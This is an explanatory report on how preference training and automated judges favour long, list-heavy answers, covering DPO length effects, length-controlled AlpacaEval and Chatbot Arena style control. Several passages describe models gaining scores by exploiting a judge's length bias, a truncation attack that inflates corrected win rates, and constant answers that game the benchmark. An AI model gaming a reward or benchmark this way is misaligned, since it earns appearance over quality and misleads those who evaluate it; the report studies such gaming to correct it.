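DPO may also add a length bias of its own to the one in the data. It scores an answer by adding up the changes in each token's log-probability. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 point and a 200-token answer gains 2, so the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores is easier to widen when the preferred answer is long. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, also note that summing over tokens promotes longer answers, and offer a variant that averages instead. *Length Desensitization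 in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove theoretically that DPO is sensitive to length. Its modified method made answers 10–40% shorter while improving measured performance, especially on reasoning.

Strong training doesn't have to make answers longer. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how far a model had moved from its starting point and how long its answers were. Some of their models with a length penalty moved much further than ordinary DPO models of the same average length, and won more comparisons.

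### Lists and bold text from a few hundred examples

A very small amount of biased data is enough to make a reward model favor formatted answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first removed every example containing the format under study from their preference data. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had a list or bold text. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 more such pairs for each format. An unbiased reward model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

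| Biased pairs added | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest dose in the table is at most about 500 pairs. In these pairs, only the format could explain the label. In ordinary data, formatting is mixed with differences in substance, so 500 naturally biased pairs would probably have a weaker effect. But ordinary datasets can contain far more than 0.7% such pairs.

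Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train chat models with DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-it, a Meta model that already used lists and bold text heavily. All four resulting models used both features more often, including the one whose reward model was trained without biased pairs, so removing formatted examples from the data was not enough to stop the growth.

Training in rounds had a stronger effect. In each round, the chat model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the chat model was trained on the results. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the chat model was about as biased towards formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass. Further rounds increased the bias well beyond that level. Reinforcement learning, which also collects new answers during training, produced more formatting than the single pass. The number of labels matters less here than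 how often the model is trained on new answers scored by the same flawed reward model. Any company that repeatedly trains on new answers from its current model could face the same problem.

The training experiments cover lists and bold text but not emoji. Zhang and colleagues tested emoji only on existing judges, which disagreed. One open model chose the version with emoji in 97% of pairs, and another did so in 15%. Training would probably add emoji to a chat model's answers with the first judge and remove them with the second.

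### What the supervised examples contribute

Long answers full of headers can also come from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates sample answers. Singhal, Park and their colleagues started their experiments with models already fine-tuned this way, so the growth they report came on top of whatever those models had learned from the sample answers.

The newest evidence on both stages comes from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families whose developers released a version from each step of training. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu at three points: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. They removed any formatting instructions from 263 open-ended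 prompts, then collected at least 30 usable answers per model to each prompt.

Many of the style differences between the two models were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the models differed more in their use of headers and of stock opening and closing phrases, but less in how densely they used lists. A standard measure of the distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final stage.

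This is good evidence that preference training does more than exaggerate every habit the model already has. It is much weaker evidence about growth, because Qiu and colleagues measured how far apart the models were, not whether both were moving in the same direction. Suppose each model puts headers in 20% of its answers. A randomly chosen answer from one model will then differ in header use from a randomly chosen answer from the other 32% of the time. If both models raise their rate to 80%, the answers will still differ 32% of the time. A large increase in headers could therefore leave this measure unchanged, and a rise in the measure could come from one model no longer using headers.

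The stage before supervised fine-tuning is harder to compare. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had to show it three worked examples first. The formatting of those examples can carry over into the model's answers. The researchers therefore treat that stage only as a reference, and the comparison can't show exactly how much formatting supervised fine-tuning added.

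Zhang and colleagues offer weaker evidence. For their experiments with repeated rounds, they replaced Meta's chat model with a version of Llama 3 that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, because it used lists and bold text much less. Meta's preference training may explain the difference, but Meta also trained its model on different sample answers.

The two stages also interact. In the derivation, the supervised model sets the starting length, m, and the spread, s, and preference training then shifts the length. The rule for lists also depends on the supervised model, since a bonus that raises the rate of lists from 10% to 45% in one model does little in a model that almost never writes them. Sample answers can thus make a format common enough for preference training to amplify, so a developer who finds too many lists in the final model may need to examine both stages.

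### What it costs to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, α, from the reward for each token in the answer. This changes the shift in the derivation to (b − α)s²/β, which is zero when α equals the bias, b. In practice, developers don't know b. If they raise α until answers stop growing, they will also cancel any growth that came with better quality.

Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with a length penalty in reinforcement learning. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. Rescaling the reward worked better on WebGPT, where it cut answers from 230 tokens to 128 and the model still won 49% of comparisons. On the other two datasets, rescaling gave lower win rates of 46% and 41%. If the simulated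 judges favoured length, these figures overstate the loss in quality.

The length penalty hurt answer quality less in DPO. Park and colleagues added it to the training formula. This gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter. Answers became much shorter, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, though neither change was statistically significant. The penalized models did better than ordinary DPO models with equally short answers, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

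*ODIN* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the reward model has one output for quality and another for length. The two outputs are trained together to predict people's choices, while an extra training term pushes the length output to track length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the chat model on the quality output alone. According to the paper, this gave a better trade-off between score and verbosity with two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

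Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting and measured how much it reduced accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. They removed test pairs that differed in the formats under study, so that a preference for lists or bold text couldn't raise a model's score. The accuracy figures below are averages over the test's four categories.

| Reward model | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version | Accuracy |
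|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Training pairs with either format deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Separate output for format | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Deleting the formatted pairs removed the bias but discarded 57% of the training data. The separate output removed the bias with no overall loss of accuracy. An early version that corrected only for bold text had reduced average accuracy to 76.1%. Bold text is rare in the data, so many training batches contained none and gave unstable estimates of the correlation. The researchers fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained the format and skipping the correction for the rest.

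A developer can also correct a reward model's scores for length after training it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it. Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a plain length penalty. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 9.22 points to a loss of 1.02.

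These results suggest that a length bias often makes reward models worse at recognizing quality, so removing it can help. But the correction assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the true difference in quality between two answers doesn't depend, on average, on their lengths. Where readers need fuller answers, as they may in medicine, that assumption is false, and the correction would penalize useful detail. ODIN's quality output has the same weakness because it must also be uncorrelated with length. RewardBench also tests only the reward model, and a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chat model.

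### From open models to closed ones

The open experiments establish that preference training is enough to cause longer answers in commercial chat models. A slight bias in the judgments can make answers much longer, even with no instruction to write at length and no change in the sample answers. The formula behind this effect doesn't depend on a model's size, so there is no obvious reason why larger models would avoid it.

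The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models. The training experiments above used models with at most eight billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test a 70-billion-parameter model. A commercial developer may have better labels, a larger reward model and a different β. It may also combine preference rewards with checks for correctness, as OpenAI says it does, which would reduce the relative influence of a length bonus. Park and colleagues write that the growth appears even in proprietary models such as GPT-4, but the source they cite dates from 2022, before GPT-4's release.

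Since at least early 2024, developers have had published methods for shortening a chat model's answers without an obvious loss of quality, which makes it even harder to infer the effect of preference training from answer length. A company's answers may stay short because a length penalty offsets a bias towards length in its preference data. If its answers get longer, the company may have left the bias uncorrected, or it may have measured the effect and decided that users were better off with more detail.

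A company could test whether its reward makes answers longer and more formatted by training two copies of the same supervised model, one with the usual reward and one with a reward corrected for length and formatting, and comparing their answers. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the supervised model or the reward model.

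## How does length-controlled AlpacaEval work, and what did it show?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates how often a chat model would beat a fixed opponent if both wrote answers of the same length. It showed that the original AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, had greatly overrated long answers, and that several open models owed part of their high rank to this bias. It can't show whether the developers of those models intended to benefit from the bias. The evidence that the corrected ranking is more accurate is also weakened because it comes from votes by people who like long answers too.

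### A judge that rewards verbosity

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions from several public datasets. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, compares a model's answers to these instructions with stored baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. An LLM judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers to each instruction in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. According to AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, a run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10. A developer can therefore test many versions of a model during training.

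Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group that maintains AlpacaEval, knew early on that the benchmark favoured longer answers. Its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warned that win rates correlated with length and that it was unclear whether longer answers were more useful. The group didn't correct the bias at first because people who had judged the same kind of answers shared it. That reason became much weaker once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AI systems could then exploit the uncorrected biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

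To measure the problem, the researchers gave six models an extra instruction to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while still including everything necessary. The table gives win rates in percent, before and after the correction for length.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
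| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Without length control, GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval score rose or fell sharply depending on one sentence in the prompt. Claude 2.1 scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under standard conditions, but much higher than it when asked for more detail.

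### The regression, term by term

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms inside the brackets add up to the log-odds of a win.

The model term, θ, is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline. It is the same for every instruction.

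The length term depends on Δ, the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds the baseline's on that instruction. Dividing Δ by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts models with very different length habits on a common scale. The tanh function then limits the result to between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and one two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model. With φ = 1, extra length adds at most 1 to the log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 73%.

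The instruction term accounts for how some tasks suit the baseline better than others. γ is the difficulty of an instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the tested model's results vary with that difficulty. Difficulty doesn't depend on the tested model, so this term isn't part of the correction, but it makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for all 805 instructions from the results of every model on the leaderboard. They then hold those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

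The length-controlled win rate comes from the same equation with Δ set to zero, which removes the length term:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψγ)

For example, suppose a model wins 50% of comparisons on instructions where its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and that φ is 1. The length term is then about 0.76. A 50% win rate means log-odds of 0, so if we ignore the instruction term, θ + 0.76 = 0 and θ = −0.76. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.76), or about 32%, so the longer answers raised the model's win rate from 32% to 50%.

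Length-controlled AlpacaEval treats length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through length. This removes the advantage a model gets from padding, but also the credit it gets for useful information that took extra characters to write.

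The equation's result can also still be read as a win rate. If model A beats model B 70% of the time, then B beats A 30% of the time, and any model scores 50% against itself. Dividing a win rate by answer length would generally break both rules.

### How much of the bias it removed

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models tested, the standard deviation between prompts fell from 25% to 10% of the average score.

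However, the correction worked better on GPT-4 Turbo than on some other models. On the log-odds scale, it removed about 78% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose scores, and almost all of Mixtral's gap, but only about 42% for Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4. Claude 2.1 could still catch up with that version of GPT-4 by being verbose, with a corrected score of 30.3% against 30.2%.

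The remaining gap could mean that the verbose answers were better or that the regression undercorrects. These prompts can't separate the two, because asking for more detail changes both content and length. Either way, the corrected score still depends on how a developer instructs the model. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that, for a version of Llama 3 trained to obey length limits, changing only the limit moved the corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

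A single length coefficient per model may be part of the problem. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts, with 100 answers to each from the same model. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer for all three, but the relationship between length and preference had a different shape each time. They concluded that correcting for length afterwards is hard without knowing that shape. AlpacaEval's regression assumes one shape for all 805 of its instructions.

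### Which models rose and fell

The correction changed the rankings on the leaderboard. The table shows some of the entries that Dubois and colleagues list from March 2024, with average answer lengths in characters.

| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
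| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM with Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8% | 27.6% | −1 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 0 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

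The three models that lost eight places all wrote answers averaging more than 2,000 characters. Their developers had used PairRM, a small published reward model, to pick preferred answers, either for training data or for submission. The Snorkel model's win rate was more than double that of the June 2023 GPT-4 before the correction and level with it afterwards.

Dubois and colleagues note that the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences, and that developers of open models may have used AlpacaEval as a target. They say the results are consistent with these models having exploited the judge's length bias.

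That cautious wording is about right. If the judge favours length, the correction will tend to lower any model that writes more than the baseline and raise any that writes less, whatever the reason for the difference. The ranking therefore shows which models benefited from the bias, but a developer could have benefited without looking at AlpacaEval. A reward model trained on similar judgments would probably share that bias, and optimizing against it would lengthen answers for the reasons given in the previous section. That would be optimizing a biased proxy, just as targeting the leaderboard would be.

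Guanaco 13B fits the hypothesis less well. It fell 12 places, the most of any model listed, but it was trained to imitate sample answers, without preference training. Its score dropped by only half a point, and it fell mainly because models with similarly low scores and shorter answers moved past it. A small correction to scores can cause a large change in rank, particularly near the bottom of a leaderboard.

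*RM-Bench* (2024) more directly supports a link with the reward model. It tested whether reward models prefer a concise good answer to a verbose bad one. Chat models trained with reward models that did well on this test gained more, relative to their raw score, when AlpacaEval corrected for length. This correlation across models may partly reflect other differences between the reward models, but it is what we would expect if length bias passes from the reward model to the chat model.

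The two Samba entries suggest that optimization did more than add length. Keeping the best of 16 answers raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the length-controlled rate by 3.9, while answers grew by only 7%. Most of the gain therefore remained after correcting for length. It could reflect a real improvement or other features that appeal to LLM judges.

The Snorkel model's results give some reason to suspect those other features, or at least the easy prompts. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of mostly technical problems, introduced in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena. On this benchmark, the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 37.9% and the Snorkel model only 20.7%, even though the Snorkel model's answers were much longer. The comparison isn't exact, because the Arena-Hard entry didn't choose the best of 16 answers. Still, the large gap on hard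 problems makes it doubtful that the two models were equally good after adjusting for length.

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval only for length, not formatting. They note that LLM judges also favour lists, and suggest adding such features to the regression as they did with length.

### Attacks on the correction

A correction for length gives developers a new way to cheat, by making bad answers short. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers lost almost every comparison, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the model won when its answers were about as long as the baseline's, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

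To limit this, the researchers regularized the regression by adding a penalty on large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model's own weakness as far as possible and uses length only to explain what remains. This cut the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, with almost no effect on ordinary models.

One alternative to the regression averages a model's win rate on instructions where its answers are longer than the baseline's with its win rate where they are shorter. The truncation attack gained 40.8 points under this method, because one of the two groups can consist of just a few good answers. Another alternative divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The attack gained only 3.6 points under that method, compared with 8.5 under the regression, but the method was more sensitive to verbose prompts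 and matched the Arena's ranking slightly less well.

The penalty on φ tends to let very verbose models keep much of the benefit of their length. If every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value stays between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is almost constant across instructions, as θ is. The data then can't separate the effect of length from the effect of model strength. Because the penalty favours a small φ, the regression will tend to attribute the advantage to strength.

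*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that estimating how good a model would be at the baseline's length requires some answers near that length, which AlpacaEval doesn't check for. One of the paper's models, trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, wrote 1,883 more characters on average than the Llama 3 model it started from. Its corrected win rate looked too high compared with its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. The paper suggests that a lack of short answers might be the reason, and that prompting such models for shorter answers could supply them.

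Researchers later obtained high win rates, even with length control, from constant answers that gave no information about the question.

### Checking the ranking against biased votes

The main evidence that the correction made AlpacaEval more accurate is that its ranking of models moved closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If there are no ties, this is equivalent to the typical gap (root mean square) between a model's positions in the two rankings falling from about 3.8 places to 2.2. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

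Agreement with Arena rankings was lower among the best models. In April 2024, LMSYS compared rankings of 20 top Arena models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.913 for the older MT-Bench and 0.941 for its own Arena-Hard. Models close together in ability are harder to rank, which probably explains part of the drop. LMSYS also argues that Spearman correlation is a poor test because it ignores how uncertain each rank is. On a measure that accounts for this uncertainty, length-controlled AlpacaEval did far better than MT-Bench. The comparison left out raw AlpacaEval, so it can't show whether correcting for length helped with these 20 models.

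A more basic problem is that Arena voters also favour longer answers, as the Arena's own style adjustment later showed. Dubois and colleagues used a ranking without that adjustment. They call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features.

Correcting for length can bring AlpacaEval closer to Arena votes even if it removes a preference for length that the voters partly share. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 1 to the log-odds of winning with the judge and 0.3 with Arena voters. Raw AlpacaEval then overstates the voters' preference by 0.7, while the corrected version, which removes the effect entirely, understates it by 0.3 and so matches the votes better. If the voters' figure were 0.6, the correction would make the match worse. The higher correlation therefore suggests that length influenced the judge considerably more than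 it influenced Arena voters. It doesn't show that the voters gave length the right weight, or that the corrected ranking is closer to true quality.

Other evidence also indicates that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did, though it is unclear by how much. Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one, because it still tended to choose the longer.

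AlpacaEval's own human data show a smaller difference between people and the GPT-4 judge. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd-workers preferred the longer one 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the judge in the first version of the benchmark. Always choosing the longer answer matched the majority's verdict 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single crowd-worker did (65.7%). If Arena voters' preference for length had been this close to the judge's, removing the length bias completely might have worsened the agreement between the AlpacaEval and Arena rankings. Arena voters may care less about length than these 16 crowd-workers did, or the judge and people may differ more at the large length differences found on the leaderboard.

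The maintainers suspect that their annotation process caused some of the crowd-workers' preference for length, and they noticed that these workers often favoured style over factual accuracy. Testing the correction properly would therefore require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on these preferences, such as whether the answers are correct or readers can use them to complete a task.

### Use since 2024

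AlpacaEval is now used mainly as a research benchmark. *SP^2DPO*, a January 2026 paper on preference training, still reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. But according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the maintainers last updated the official leaderboard on 27 December 2024, and it includes none of the leading models released in 2026.

The original judge is also being retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two shutdown dates for that version of GPT-4 Turbo, 26 March and 23 October 2026. A developer replying to *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum wrote that it became unavailable on the earlier date, and OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns omits it. Researchers can switch to another judge, but their scores won't be comparable with the old ones. When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, the June 2023 GPT-4's corrected win rate fell from 30.2% to 20.5%, although the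 five models they compared stayed in the same order.

Arena-Hard is the closest replacement. LMSYS built it from 500 demanding prompts selected from 200,000 Arena queries, which addresses the complaint that AlpacaEval's instructions are too simple. Its first version had no correction for length. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, the model's score rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. Telling it to be chatty also lengthened its answers by at least 10%, but raised its score by less than one point with either judge. Length may therefore affect these judges' scores less than the appearance of detail, which a character count can't measure.

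## How does style control in Chatbot Arena work, and what did it change?

Style control estimates how models in Chatbot Arena would rank if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. It does for Arena's human votes roughly what length control did for AlpacaEval's LLM judge. When LMSYS introduced it in August 2024, some small models fell several places and some older Claude and GPT-4 models rose, but the leader stayed first. Arena now appears to use a style-controlled ranking by default for ordinary chat.

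### Four extra terms in the regression

Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high in the Arena and why Claude ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* responded by adding four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The estimated chance that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

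P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The βs are the models' strengths, as before. Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one style feature, and the matching γ measures how strongly votes follow that feature. If two answers are alike on all four features, the style terms are zero and only the difference in strength remains. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by these βs.

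LMSYS calculates each z from the two answers' counts of tokens, headers and so on:

z = normalize((A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap gives a ratio of about 0.02 (20/1,020) between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but about 0.33 (20/60) between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, so it counts 17 times as much in the shorter pair. That is sensible because few readers would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, but 20 tokens can add a second sentence to a short one. AlpacaEval's correction treats both gaps alike because it uses only the difference.

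The ratio is a cruder measure for features that many answers lack, such as headers. It reaches its maximum of 1 when one answer has no headers, whether the other has one or ten, but ten headers against five gives only 0.33. The header term therefore depends heavily on whether only one of the two answers has headers.

LMSYS also estimates one set of γs for all models, whereas Dubois and colleagues fit a separate length coefficient for each model in AlpacaEval. As in AlpacaEval, the regression can't separate a constant difference in length from a difference in strength. It therefore estimates voters' preferences about length from variation between battles, when a model writes more or less than usual relative to its opponent, and then applies them to lasting differences between models.

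### What the coefficients are worth

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone. The coefficients are in log-odds.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS's post doesn't define "normalize", but the usual method gives each feature a standard deviation of 1. On that assumption, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent, on the relative scale, would win about 56% of otherwise even matches. Arena scores use the same scale as chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. One unit of log-odds therefore equals about 174 points, and one standard deviation of length equals about 43. The corresponding figures for lists, headers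 and bold text are about 5, 4 and 3 points.

The post doesn't convert a standard deviation into a number of words. As a hypothetical example, if the standard deviation were 0.2 before normalization, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent would have 1.5 times as many tokens.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer but otherwise similar in style. A 60% win rate means log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so the predicted win rate for answers of equal length is 54%. A's rating lead shrinks from about 70 points to 27.

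These results support the idea that extra length raises the proxy score, which is one of the conditions for overoptimization, at least when the proxy is Arena votes. The effect is close in size to the slight bias in the earlier worked example, which was enough to lengthen answers by two standard deviations. However, the evidence is observational, and LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also be better.

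The coefficient for lists is 0.111 without length in the regression and 0.031 with it, because answers with more list items also tend to be longer. When a regression leaves out length, lists get credit for some of its effect. In an ordinary linear regression, that credit equals the coefficient for length multiplied by how much length rises with lists. Here the numbers fit if one standard deviation more list items goes with about 0.32 standard deviations more length:

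0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32 ≈ 0.111

The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, but it suggests that nearly three quarters of lists' apparent appeal is due to the greater length of the answers that contain them. Leaving formatting out of the regression, by contrast, barely changes the coefficient for length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that formatting had only second-order effects. That holds when a list replaces a paragraph of the same length. But if using a list leads a model to add five more items, the regression attributes most of the resulting votes to length.

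### Which models rose and fell

The rank changes need careful reading because of how the leaderboard used to calculate ranks. According to LMArena, the company that later took over the site, it reported an "optimistic" rank, which was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above the model's own. Several models could share a rank, and new models with few votes tended to rank flatteringly high because their intervals were wide.

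The table shows some of the overall ranks that LMSYS reported in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
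| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell from joint sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. GPT-4o mini fell five places, which supports the view of users who thought its rank was too high.

The column for formatting alone doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because formatting partly stands in for length when length is missing from the regression. It is safer to control for length first and then add formatting. Grok-2 mini fell nine places with the control for length and another three when formatting was added. GPT-4o mini fell two places and then three more. Claude 3 Opus moved two places with the control for length and four more with formatting.

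Formatting affected some models' ranks more than its small coefficients might suggest. A model that differs from its rivals in lists, headers and bold text gets all three adjustments, and a few points can move a model several places where many have similar scores.

The ranking for hard prompts, a category of more demanding questions, changed about as much, so style evidently made a difference even on difficult requests. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th and Grok-2 mini from fifth to 13th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first. Length was clearly the larger factor in Grok-2 mini's fall, since controlling for length alone put it 12th and controlling for formatting alone put it eighth.

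LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed sixth after the full adjustment. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third.

chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, stayed first in both rankings with every combination of controls. Its lead may have shrunk, since ranks don't show the gap between scores, but length and the three counted kinds of formatting don't explain its first place. A model that owed its position mainly to padding and bullets should have fallen.

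### The same correction with different voters

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, later applied a similar regression to votes from its own users. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks users mid-conversation to compare the next answer with another model's. The regression includes differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time. It uses plain differences in counts, whereas LMSYS uses ratios.

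The left-hand answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw figures partly reflect which models write long answers, but the regression, which accounts for the models' strengths, also showed a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers.

In this case style control did change the leader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and controlling for length alone produced the same drop. GPT-5 Chat rose from joint second to first. For OpenAI's o3, the effects of the different controls offset each other. It often returned unformatted text, so controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth, but with all the controls together it was ninth again.

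Scale AI's users also favoured answers that took longer to load. The researchers suggest that people may associate a wait with more careful thinking, though they acknowledge that something else could explain the correlation. A developer who trains on such votes could reward slowness as well as length.

### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025 the Arena's operators added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the style control regression, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. To label tone, they gave each full conversation to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded the chatbot's side on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and judge the chatbot's language and emotional expression, not whether the subject was cheerful.

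| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

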